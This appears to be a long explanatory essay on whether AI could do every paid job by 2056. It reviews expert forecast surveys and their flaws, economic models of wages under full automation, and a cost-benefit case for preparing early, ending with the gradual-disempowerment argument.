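Slow adoption can also hold back capability. If a nursing robot has to practise on real wards before it can do the job, hospitals that keep it out also prevent it from improving. Google's driverless cars spent eleven years on public roads before the company offered driverless rides to everyone. If hospitals first allowed a nursing robot onto their wards in 2046, and it needed as long, it would not be ready until 2057.

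## What experts forecast, and how good their forecasts have been

No trend shows when machines could do every job, so another approach is to ask the people who build them. AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It published the latest results in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, but the researchers had answered in December 2024. The 2024 dates in the table come from Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site.

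| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of FAOL by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) covers every task, and full automation of labour (FAOL) covers every occupation. In 2024, 2,052 of 19,874 researchers replied to a survey by AI Impacts, which left out those it had invited by mistake.

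In eight years, the forecast date for HLMI moved 19 years earlier, so the expected wait shrank from 45 years to 18. These forecasts don't fit the old joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away.

The largest change came between 2022 and 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, when the HLMI date moved by 13 years and the FAOL date by 48. Part of this may be because AI Impacts invited authors at six conferences instead of two. But if a year of news can move a forecast that far, the forecast probably had little basis.

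The latest answers are also old. They date from December 2024, before the release of GPT-5 and before any model could pass 41 percent of the Remote Labor Index. Respondents might well give earlier dates today.

The thirty-year mark, 2056, falls between the latest 50 percent dates for HLMI and FAOL. In 2023, Grace and colleagues also reported that the researchers' combined forecast reached 10 percent in 2027 for HLMI and in 2037 for FAOL. If the FAOL forecast rises in a straight line from 10 percent in 2037 to 50 percent in 2116, it reaches about 20 percent in 2056. So the same survey implies a chance of either more than half or about a fifth, depending on which question we use.

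### Why the two dates are so far apart

HLMI covers every task, including those that nobody pays for, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI. Yet in all four surveys, the forecast date for FAOL was 56 to 104 years later. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the 2024 survey still don't know why.

*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* points out that AI Impacts put the two questions to different participants. The groups were too large for chance to produce a gap of this size four times in the same direction. But the design meant that hardly anyone had to give contradictory answers. A researcher asked both questions would probably have noticed that 2042 and 2098 conflict.

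The method of averaging affects the 10 percent dates more than the gap. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers and then averages the curves. In 2016 the averaged curve gave FAOL a 10 percent chance within 20 years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) lists the median answers to the same question, which were 50 years for a 10 percent chance, 100 years for 50 percent and 200 years for 90 percent. The 10 percent date was therefore 2036 using the averaged curve and 2066 using the median answer.

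Suppose one researcher in ten is certain that full automation will be possible within 20 years and the other nine are certain that it won't. The average probability is 10 percent, although most of the researchers give it no chance. The 10 percent date of 2037 in the 2023 survey may therefore reflect a confident minority more than a widely shared view. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* introduces a report in which Tom Adamczewski tests different ways of combining the 2023 answers. But AI Impacts averaged the FAOL and HLMI answers in the same way, so averaging alone can't explain why the FAOL dates are so much later. In 2016, even the median for FAOL was 100 years, more than twice the 45 years for HLMI.

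A difference in wording may explain some of the gap. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster or a ban will stop AI research for good. Her forecast for FAOL can't reach 50 percent until the year by which she would give it a 62.5 percent chance if research continued, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That could easily push her 50 percent date back by a decade or more, since forecasts tend to rise slowly in the later years.

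Some respondents may also have been thinking of adoption, despite the instructions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, suggests that people may expect humans to bar AI from taking over at least one job completely. FAOL covers all occupations, so for anyone who read the question this way, a single protected job, such as priest, could delay the date by centuries.

Finally, the example occupations listed before the FAOL question may have made people more cautious, since it is easier to think of obstacles to automating a surgeon's job than to automating "every task". This explanation and the one about adoption seem the most plausible. AI Impacts could test both by giving some participants the FAOL question without the examples and telling others to assume that the law allows machines to do any job.

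Until someone runs such a test, neither date deserves much trust. The FAOL question is closer to the capability claim, but people seem more likely to misread it. Both dates are probably a little late for the claim, because it only requires machines to match people.

### Who answers and how the question is put

About nine in ten of the researchers invited in 2024 didn't reply. To keep interest in the subject from deciding who took part, AI Impacts obscured the topic in its invitations and paid participants, according to its *FAQ*. In 2023 Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates. This reduces the concern about differences between known groups, but it doesn't show whether researchers with different opinions were equally likely to reply. For example, if 30 percent of researchers expected HLMI by 2042 and were twice as likely to reply as the rest, they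 would make up 46 percent of respondents.

According to Portfolio, AI Impacts also thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies are underrepresented because those companies now publish less. Staff at these companies see new models before anyone else. But people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to join such companies, and many employees own shares in them. Including more of these researchers would probably make the forecast dates earlier, but not necessarily more accurate.

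Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts asks some people for the year in which the chance reaches 50 percent, and others for the chance by a particular year. The second group's answers tend to imply later dates. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argue that the framing of a different question, on human extinction, encourages people to take the danger seriously. Asking for a year may similarly encourage people to assume that such a year will come.

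### Other surveys and forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of experts about AGI, which it defines as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In its 2026 update, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. The experts' figures therefore imply roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050, half of the 80 percent. The definition demands more skill than the capability claim but leaves out physical jobs such as plumbing and dishwashing.

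An earlier question to the same panel shows how much wording matters. *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the average expert gave a 23 percent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 and a 28 percent chance of slow progress. A commenter objects that the experts had instead predicted what share of the panel would later choose each description. If every expert were sure that 23 percent of the panel would call progress rapid, none of them would expect the panel as a whole to call it that. The objection seems right to the extent that the question asked for shares, and it is a good reason not to quote the 23 percent as a probability.

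Forecasters on Metaculus give much earlier dates. In July 2026 their median date for the "first general AI system" was October 2032. To count, a system has to pass a long Turing test, do well on exam and programming questions, and assemble a model car from instructions. A system could do all of that and still be unable to find a leak under a floor. The forecasters are also volunteers who choose which questions to answer.

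At three AI conferences in 2018, Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked a question much closer to the capability claim, which was what share of people's current paid tasks AI could feasibly automate. The median answer was 21.5 percent at the time, 40 percent in five years and 60 percent in ten. Respondents gave even odds that AI could automate 90 percent of tasks within 25 years (by 2043) and 99 percent within 50 years (by 2068). They expected the step from 90 to 99 percent to take as long as the rise from 21.5 to 90. The year 2056 falls about halfway through that step, so on these forecasts AI could by then do nearly all paid tasks, but not yet all.

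When the computer scientist Toby Walsh surveyed experts and the public in 2017, the experts typically expected human-level machines decades later than the public did. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel now shows the opposite pattern. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than experts in 71 percent of the forecasts. The median expert, however, expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

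A forecast can depend as much on how the achievement is defined as on who makes the forecast. In a survey from 2012 and 2013, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence as the ability to carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median respondent gave it an even chance of being achieved by some time between 2040 and 2050. The 2024 respondents named a similar date for a much harder achievement, so comparing the dates alone understates how much expectations have risen.

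Some researchers think AGI has already arrived. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers. In the poll, AGI meant a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22 percent said it already exists, another 44 percent expected it within five years, and 52 percent thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. These figures add up to 118 percent, so at least 18 percent must think both that AGI requires a breakthrough and that it is here or less than five years away. The sample is small, but it shows that researchers can disagree about whether the event they are forecasting has already happened.

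### Forecasts that came too early and too late

The most famous failed forecast closely resembles the claim that AI could do any paid human job within thirty years. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. By 1985 they could do very little of it. Simon had seen early programs prove theorems in logic, which is hard for people, and seems to have assumed that skills people find easier would soon follow. Forecasters today could make the same mistake by assuming that progress in software work will soon carry over to physical work such as plumbing.

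Simon's choice of twenty years was typical. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected decades of predictions about human-level AI and found that more than a third put it between 15 and 25 years ahead. A date that far off is near enough to interest people, but nobody can soon prove it wrong. The 2024 respondents' date for HLMI was also within that range, at 18 years ahead, which is some reason to be suspicious of it. But Simon's failure is only weak evidence about 2056, because no machine of his time could do a measurable share of paid work.

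Other forecasters expected progress much later than it came. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best AI score on MATH, a set of competition problems. The best score was then about 7 percent, and they expected it to reach about 13 percent by June 2022 and about 50 percent by 2025. It reached 50 percent in June 2022, about three years earlier than they had predicted.

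Researchers in the 2016 AI Impacts survey underestimated AI's progress on some tasks and overestimated it on others. They expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, and chatbots were doing so by 2023. They thought AI would need about 34 years to match the best students in the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's problems, where the best student had scored 90. They also expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant within about six years, but ten years later robots are still far slower.

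This pattern suggests we shouldn't correct every forecast in the same direction. Researchers were too cautious about text and mathematics, but too optimistic about handling clothes. Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists was also too early, and it concerned a whole occupation rather than a test.

Forecasts for a single year have been more accurate. A survey at the start of 2025 asked people to predict that year's benchmark scores, company revenues and public attitudes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* concludes that the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care. So forecasters don't always underestimate AI. But accurate one-year forecasts of benchmark scores are little evidence that anyone can predict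 the automation of nursing thirty years ahead.

### Frey and Osborne's 47 percent

In the best-known forecast about jobs, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated in 2013 that 47 percent of American employment was at high risk of computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two. They were estimating what machines could do and didn't try to predict how many jobs would be lost, though people often quote the figure as a prediction that half of all jobs would disappear.

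Frey and Osborne asked machine-learning researchers to help label 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then trained a program to extend those labels to 702 occupations, using nine features from O*NET, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. An occupation counted as high-risk if the program gave it a probability of automation above 70 percent. The estimate therefore depends on what experts thought in 2013 about 70 jobs.

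In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn repeated the exercise for the OECD using data on individual workers' tasks, since two people with the same job title may do quite different work. They found that only 9 percent of American jobs were at high risk. Looking at tasks made automation seem further away here but closer in the AI Impacts surveys, so there is no simple rule for adjusting one kind of estimate to match the other.

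The ranking of jobs has held up less well than the total. Frey and Osborne's program gave application software developers a 4 percent chance of being automatable, dishwashers 77 percent and roofers 90 percent. AI now writes most of the code at one of the companies that develop it, while no robot can take over an ordinary roofer's job. Software developers still do much that AI can't, so their low score may still prove right for the occupation as a whole. But the experts of 2013 expected originality to protect workers more than dexterity would, and so far the opposite has been closer to the truth.

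## Whether people would still have paid work if machines could do it all

Even if machines could do every job that exists today, people might still have paid work. They might do new jobs, or keep old ones because the machines that could do them better are in use elsewhere. The pay for that work is harder to predict.

### Why earlier machines didn't end paid work

Machines have been replacing workers for more than two centuries, yet most adults in rich countries still have jobs. The usual explanation is that the amount of work isn't fixed. When a machine makes cloth cheaper, people buy more cloth or spend the savings on something else, and someone has to produce what they buy. Economists call the belief that the amount of work is fixed the "lump of labour fallacy". New technology also creates jobs directly, as electricity did for electricians and the telephone did for operators.

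Autor (2024), in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, calls the fear of running out of jobs misplaced. Everyone who will turn 30 in 2053 has already been born, and birth rates have fallen so far that he expects rich countries to run out of workers before they run out of jobs. He also thinks AI can make more people's skills valuable. A nail gun saves a roofer time but is dangerous for a hobbyist to use, and AI might similarly help people with some medical training make decisions that only doctors make now. He presents this as something we could achieve, not as a forecast.

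New jobs are also hard to imagine in advance. Noah Smith's *What if everyone is wrong about what AI does?* (2024) gives the example of electric motors, which factory owners first used as direct replacements for steam engines, with little benefit. They didn't reorganise their factories around small motors at each workbench until the 1920s, more than thirty years later. This created work for people who ran and maintained the new machine tools. So if we can't name the jobs people will do in 2056, that is poor evidence that there won't be any.

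The record is less comforting for workers who lose their jobs. Autor accepts that the Luddites, the English textile workers who protested against machines, were right to be afraid, since working-class living standards took five decades to start rising. New work may also be appearing more slowly than it used to. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that new tasks for American workers roughly kept pace with automation from 1947 to 1987, but replaced only about half of the automated tasks over the next thirty years.

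### Leontief's horses

The historical argument works only if people can do some of the new tasks better or more cheaply than machines. A power loom could weave, but it couldn't repair itself or sell the cloth, so people still had other work to do. If machines could do every existing job, including designing new machines, they could probably learn most new jobs too. The amount of work might then keep growing, but machines would do all of the increase.

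Autor's reasons for optimism depend on the same condition. A shortage of 30-year-olds matters only if nothing else can do their work, and a machine that can roof a house alone doesn't need a skilled roofer to operate it. Autor attributes high pay to scarce expertise. Air traffic controllers, for example, earn nearly four times as much as crossing guards because few people can do their job. By the same reasoning, a skill that machines could supply cheaply and without limit would earn very little.

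In 1983 the Nobel-winning economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses. He expected people to become less important to production, just as horses had in farming, where tractors first reduced the need for them and then eliminated it. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew about sixfold between 1840 and 1900, even as railways took over long journeys, because people still needed them to carry goods to and from the stations. Engines then took over the short trips and the ploughing too, and by 1960 the number of animals had fallen by almost nine-tenths.

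Unlike horses, people can learn new jobs, which is probably the main reason automation hasn't made them redundant so far. But that advantage would shrink if machines could learn the new jobs just as quickly. Customers would still want some work done by a person. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that people also still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer horses than before the car.

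### Comparative advantage

Another reason people might keep their jobs applies even if machines are better at everything. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, explains it with an AI that can work as either a doctor or an electrical engineer. The table uses his figures, except for the 50 dollars, which he does not specify.

| | Value of an hour as a doctor | Value of an hour as an engineer |
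|---|---|---|
| AI system | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Human doctor | $200 | $50 |

The AI is better at both jobs. But suppose there is only one AI system, and it can do only one job at a time. If it sees the patient while the doctor tries engineering, they produce 1,050 dollars of value in an hour. If they swap, they produce 2,200. Economists say the doctor has a comparative advantage in medicine, because an hour of medicine costs only 50 dollars of lost engineering when she does it and 2,000 when the AI does.

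Smith concludes that people could keep many of today's jobs and be paid well for them. If AI raised national output per person to $10 million a year, rich patients would readily pay $2,000 for an appointment. He doesn't think cheaper computing would change this. More AI would make society richer, and a richer society would want more from AI, so taking AI away from its most valuable uses would still be expensive.

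Susskind makes a similar argument, which he calls a "general equilibrium limit" on automation. Once wages and prices have adjusted, machines needn't do every task they could, because leaving people idle would waste their labour. Even if the footballer Lionel Messi were the world's fastest knitter, he should still play football and leave the knitting to others. But Susskind adds that no economic law guarantees the remaining work would pay enough to live on.

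Smith also qualified his conclusion when he reposted the essay in 2026. He stressed that he was describing a possibility, and that it requires a limit on AI that doesn't also apply to people. A shortage of computing would be such a limit, as would a law restricting the land and energy that data centres may use.

### How wages could fall below subsistence

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, accepts that people would always have a comparative advantage in something. He objects that this doesn't guarantee any minimum level of pay. Anyone can find work by accepting low enough wages, but those wages might not be enough to buy food.

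He starts from a standard formula for an economy's output,

Y = A × L^a × K^b,

where L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which is

wage = a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b.

Because a is less than 1, adding labour lowers the wage if nothing else changes. Machines that can replace workers in every task count as labour, so building many of them would be like adding billions of people to the workforce.

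Suppose a is 0.6 and b is 0.4, and machines increase the supply of labour a hundredfold. If capital and technology stay the same, the wage falls by 84 percent. If capital also grows a hundredfold, the wage returns to where it started. Barnett thinks capital could lag for a while, because the world's computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling America's railways would be a huge project.

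Land is a more lasting problem because investment can't produce more of it. Suppose we add land to the formula with an exponent of 0.1 and lower capital's exponent to 0.3. If labour and capital both grow a hundredfold, output grows about 63-fold, but the wage still falls by 37 percent, so an hour of work buys less.

Better technology could prevent that fall. In this example, A would have to rise by about 58 percent, which seems achievable if machines speed up research. Barnett therefore thinks wages could rise for many years after such machines arrive, but he doesn't think technology can improve forever. Even 1 percent growth a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

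Once progress slows, he expects a return to the conditions before the Industrial Revolution, when farmland was scarce and population growth kept most people poor. Wages couldn't stay below subsistence for long then, because workers starved and the supply of labour shrank. With machines, wages could stay below that level, because machines could keep working for a wage that covered their energy but wouldn't feed a person.

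Barnett guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence before 2045, and a 2 in 3 chance before 2125. His argument about the limits of technology is hard to fault, but he thinks we are still far from those limits, so the argument gives little reason to worry about 2056. The 2045 date depends on machine workers multiplying much faster than the factories and roads they need, which is less certain. His forecast also covers only wages, and people could still live well on investments, welfare or charity if they had access to them.

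### The price of machine labour

Smith and Barnett disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Smith accepts that if producing more AI took only energy, the owners of AI might bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford food. They differ in their assumptions about what stays scarce. Smith thinks computing power could stay scarce, because the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years. Barnett assumes that machine workers can multiply until they run short of inputs that people also need, such as land.

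A comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a good wage, because an employer has little reason to pay a person more than a machine would cost for the same work. Suppose a human doctor is as good as the AI and has a comparative advantage in seeing patients. If an engineering firm would pay 2,000 dollars to rent the computing that an appointment takes, she could charge nearly 2,000. If the same computing rented for 5 dollars, she couldn't charge much more than 5, however rich her patients were, unless they specifically wanted a person.

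Even a very low wage might not keep the doctor in work. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI* objects that Smith's model depends on simplifying assumptions that fail in conditions very different from those it was made for. One may be that employing a person uses no resources the machines need. If a consulting room earns its owner 300 dollars an hour with a machine in it but only 200 with the doctor in it, the owner would lose money by employing her even if she worked for free. Smith himself notes that horses had a similar problem, because their stables took up expensive city land.

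In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo formally models work after AGI, when computing can do all economically valuable work. Restrepo separates "bottleneck" work, which the economy needs in order to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which it doesn't. In the model, as computing grows, machines take over all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work. A worker's wage ends up matching the value of the computing it would take to replace her.

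On these assumptions, workers don't have to become poorer and might even earn more than ever, but their share of national income falls towards zero because computing keeps growing and the number of workers doesn't. If it took a million computers to replace every worker, people would contribute a third of all output in an economy with two million computers. With a hundred million computers, they would contribute about 1 percent, so output would barely fall if they all stopped working.

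### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

In September 2026, Anthropic published three scenarios by Korinek and colleagues for what AI could do to the American economy by 2030. Korinek is an academic economist, but he also sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, according to Sablik, who interviewed him for the Richmond Fed. It isn't obvious which way this would bias the results, since an AI company may want its products to look powerful but doesn't want to be blamed for mass unemployment. The economists call the scenarios illustrations and give no probabilities for them.

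The model has two groups of workers. Cognitive workers, about 62 percent of the total, have management, professional, sales and office jobs. Everyone else, such as builders and electricians, does work that AI doesn't directly affect in the model. The table compares wages and GDP with those in an economy without AI.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
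| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Wages of cognitive workers | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages of other workers | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Workers' share of national income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the extreme scenario, workers as a whole earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, because they receive 45 percent of a larger economy instead of 60 percent of a smaller one. All the extra income goes to the owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues calculate that moving about 9 percent of GDP to cognitive workers would make up their losses and still leave everyone else more than 20 percent better off.

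Unemployment alone can understate the damage. If wages adjust freely in the extreme scenario, only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed, but their pay is 42 percent lower than it would have been without AI. Nearly all of them have jobs because they have accepted much lower pay. Barnett thinks the argument from comparative advantage overlooks this possibility.

The results also depend on how quickly investors supply new capital. The extreme scenario normally raises the average wage by 9.7 percent, but when Korinek and colleagues made the supply of capital much less responsive, the average wage fell by 9.2 percent. This result is similar to Barnett's short-run argument, and it comes from a model where AI does less than a third of all work.

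However, even the extreme scenario is far from full automation. In it, office workers who lose their jobs look for work as builders or electricians, and wages in those jobs rise by a third because machines can't do them. The model leaves out advances in robotics, which is largely why it stops at 2030. If robots could do the other jobs too, displaced workers would have to compete with machines wherever they looked for work.

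### What economists expect by 2050

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked economists to forecast the labour force participation rate, the share of American adults who have a job or are looking for one. The rate is now about 62 percent, and the median forecast for 2050 was 58.3 percent.

The survey also included a scenario of rapid progress, in which by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. The median forecast for 2050 in that scenario is 55 percent, compared with about 59 percent if progress is slow. The difference is roughly 10 million people. Most of the rest of the decline comes from causes such as an ageing population.

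The typical economist expects more than half of adults to be working or looking for work twenty years after machines have surpassed people at most tasks. Many of these economists pointed out that earlier technologies, such as electricity and personal computers, took decades to affect the economy. That is a good reason to expect slow adoption, but it doesn't show what would happen once adoption was complete. The scenario also doesn't assume that machines can do everything.

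The economists are much less sure about the rapid scenario than the 55 percent figure makes them seem. Their combined forecast gives about a 14 percent chance that participation would be below 45 percent in 2050. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly because they had different views about what very capable AI would do to the economy, rather than about how soon it would arrive.

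The economists also expect different kinds of jobs to decline than Korinek and colleagues do. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expects white-collar jobs to still make up about a fifth of the labour force in 2050, while skilled trades and industrial jobs shrink from 13 to 8 percent and care and service jobs grow to 57 percent. The forecasts differ partly because this scenario includes capable robots.

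The participation rate is an incomplete measure of whether people still have paid work. It counts someone who has been looking for a job for a year the same as someone who has one, and it doesn't change when a worker's wages are halved. A country with a rate of 55 percent could therefore be a prosperous one with more retired people or a poor one where millions want better work.

### Employment so far

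The best-known evidence that AI is already reducing employment comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford. In 2025 they found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to other workers since generative AI became widespread. Older workers were much less affected. In an August 2026 update, they estimated that these young workers' employment was 19 percent below that of their peers, but found no widespread displacement.

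One explanation is that AI can do the simple tasks that firms used to give to beginners, while experienced staff still do the rest. But other studies, which Karger and colleagues summarise, cast doubt on this. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it wasn't linked to whether their employers had adopted AI. If AI were replacing beginners, the firms that used it should have cut back more. Something else may have reduced hiring, such as the rise in interest rates that began in 2022.

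The Danish result doesn't fully rule out AI as a cause, since a firm might stop hiring beginners in anticipation of adopting AI. But there is little sign of a large effect on the whole economy. Another study found that the mix of occupations in the United States had stayed broadly stable. A third found that employment in the sectors most exposed to AI had grown more slowly than elsewhere since late 2022, although wages there hadn't fallen.

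We can't tell from these figures which of Korinek and colleagues' scenarios we are in, since nearly all the differences between them appear after 2027. The figures are even weaker evidence about full automation, because machines can do only some of today's work. Even the complete automation of one occupation wouldn't show what full automation would do to wages. When automatic switching replaced telephone operators, they could look for jobs that machines couldn't do. Nobody has yet observed what happens to wages when no such jobs are left.

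## The case against complacency

Nobody knows whether machines will be able to do every job by 2056, or what would happen to wages if they could. Waiting until somebody does know can be sensible, but it can also be complacent. Complacency here means treating a serious prospect as needing no preparation, for reasons that don't support that conclusion.

### Impossible, improbable, distant or harmless

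People who aren't worried about full automation may think it is impossible, improbable, distant or harmless. These views are easy to confuse because all four lead to doing nothing, but each needs different evidence.

Anyone who thinks AI could never do every paid job needs an example of a job that no machine could ever do, and nobody has produced a convincing one. Even a good example would be little reason for complacency, because if machines could do every job except a judge's, nearly everyone would still be competing with them.

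It is more reasonable to think full automation improbable. A sceptic can point out that robots are clumsy, that driverless cars have been long delayed, and that a single job AI couldn't do would make the capability claim false. But a low probability isn't always a reason to ignore something. Most homeowners insure against fire, although a typical house has well under a 1 percent chance of burning in any year.

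Someone who thinks AI that can do any paid human job is far off still needs to know how long preparation takes. If that AI is sixty years away and preparation takes ten, there is no hurry. But a person whose best guess is 2090 may see a one-in-five chance of it happening by 2056, and should plan for that too.

The history of earlier machines can't show that full automation would be harmless, because it contains no evidence about people's incomes when machines can do everything. Complacency would be reasonable for someone with good grounds to expect the owners of the machines to share the gains.

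People often use evidence for one attitude to support a different one. For example, they treat the slow adoption of AI in radiology as a sign that full automation is impossible.

### The argument for starting now

The argument against complacency has four premises:

1. The chance that machines will be able to do all or nearly all paid work within thirty years isn't small.
2. If they took over the work of an unprepared society, the harm would be very large.
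3. Useful preparation takes decades.
4. A clear warning may come too late.

On the first premise, the latest survey of AI researchers implies that the chance of AI being able to do every paid job by 2056 is about a fifth or more than half, depending on the question. The researchers may be badly wrong. But to reject the premise, someone would have to be confident that the chance is only a few percent, and nobody's forecasting record justifies that confidence. The need for adoption makes harm less likely than capability, but harm could also come sooner, because machines could severely reduce wages before they can do every job.

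The second premise is about more than pay, because many people in the United States also get their health insurance and most of their retirement savings through work. In *AI Researcher Moshe Vardi* (Kumar, 2016), Vardi worries about how everyone could make a living if the economy stopped creating enough jobs, and he thinks high unemployment could lead to violence. Kumar describes how the loss of manufacturing jobs crippled parts of the American Rust Belt. People who had earned $25 an hour with benefits often ended up in service jobs at $12 without them, while much of the economy was still hiring.

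Careers are the clearest example of the third premise. Someone who starts work at 22 in 2026 will be 52 in 2056, which is late to learn a new profession but too early to retire. Her decisions about training, a mortgage and a pension assume thirty or forty years of wages. Pension systems change even more slowly. In 1983 the US Congress raised the normal retirement age from 65 to 67, and the change takes full effect only in 2027. Norway discovered a large oil field in 1969 but created a fund to save the proceeds only in 1990, and made the first deposit in 1996. Taxes would also need rebuilding, since more than four-fifths of US federal revenue comes from individual income and payroll taxes, which people pay mostly out of wages.

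Some preparation is quick, though. In 2020 the US government began sending payments to most households within about three weeks of Congress approving them. A government could therefore leave emergency payments until later, but not the schooling of people who will be in mid-career in 2056.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Adoption takes years, so employment and wages would probably start to change well before machines could do the last job. But the change might be hard to interpret, as economists still disagree about whether AI has reduced hiring of young workers since 2022. And a clear warning in 2046 could leave time to change the tax system, but a worker who started in 2026 at 22 would already be 42.

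### What preparation is worth

Suppose a country has a national income of $1,000 billion a year. Preparing for full automation costs it $1 billion a year for thirty years, or $30 billion in total. If machines displace most workers and the country isn't prepared, it loses $100 billion a year for ten years, or $1,000 billion in total. Preparation would avoid a fifth of that loss, or $200 billion.

If *p* is the probability of this happening, preparing is better than doing nothing when

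*p* × 200 > 30,

so when *p* is above 15 percent. At 20 percent, the country spends 30 to avoid an expected loss of 40. At 5 percent, it spends 30 to avoid an expected loss of 10.

But the country could also wait for a clear warning. Suppose a late, hurried programme would cost $20 billion and avoid only $120 billion of the loss. The country pays for it only if the warning comes, so waiting is worth *p* × (120 − 20), or 100*p*. Preparing now is worth 200*p* − 30, so it is the better choice only when *p* is above 30 percent. Someone who puts the probability at 20 percent should therefore wait, even though preparing now would be better than never preparing.

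The threshold is lower if some of the preparation is useful even without such AI. If half of the $30 billion pays for itself either way, preparing now really costs only $15 billion, and the threshold falls from 30 percent back to 15 percent. The table gives the expected net benefit of each policy, in billions of dollars, compared with never preparing.

| Probability | Prepare now | Prepare now, half useful anyway | Wait for a warning |
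|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −20 | −5 | 5 |
| 20% | 10 | 25 | 20 |
| 40% | 50 | 65 | 40 |

All of these numbers are invented, and the thresholds depend on them. If preparation, early or late, avoided twice as much loss at the same cost, preparing now would beat waiting once the probability reached about 17 percent, instead of 30. Discounting losses that are decades away would raise the thresholds, and giving extra weight to disasters would lower them. In any version, the case for starting now depends on the probability, on how much worse late preparation would be, and on how much of the early spending would be useful anyway.

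### Gradual disempowerment

People might lose influence over governments and companies as well as income. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states and companies serve people partly because they depend on them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need staff. Workers can strike or resign, and a government that impoverishes its people loses tax revenue. If machines did the work, governments and companies would have less reason to serve people.

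On this account, institutions slowly stop serving human interests without anyone having to seize power. Each company or ministry hands one more decision to AI because AI makes it better or more cheaply. The changes can reinforce each other. For instance, companies that no longer need workers may lobby against rules that protect them, and a government funded by taxes from those companies has less reason to refuse. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, although critical of the paper, credits it with a similar point about culture. Until now, a culture has had to keep its people productive to survive, but that constraint would disappear.

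Some writers compare this to the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to be less democratic and worse governed. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a version by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine called the "intelligence curse". *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue for taxing AI before governments lose their incentive to look after people. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Their governments have spent a lot of oil money on public jobs and subsidies for citizens. But those citizens can't vote their rulers out, so the Gulf is better evidence that people could lose their influence than that they would become destitute. Norway has plenty of oil and has remained democratic, probably because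 it was a stable democracy before it found any.

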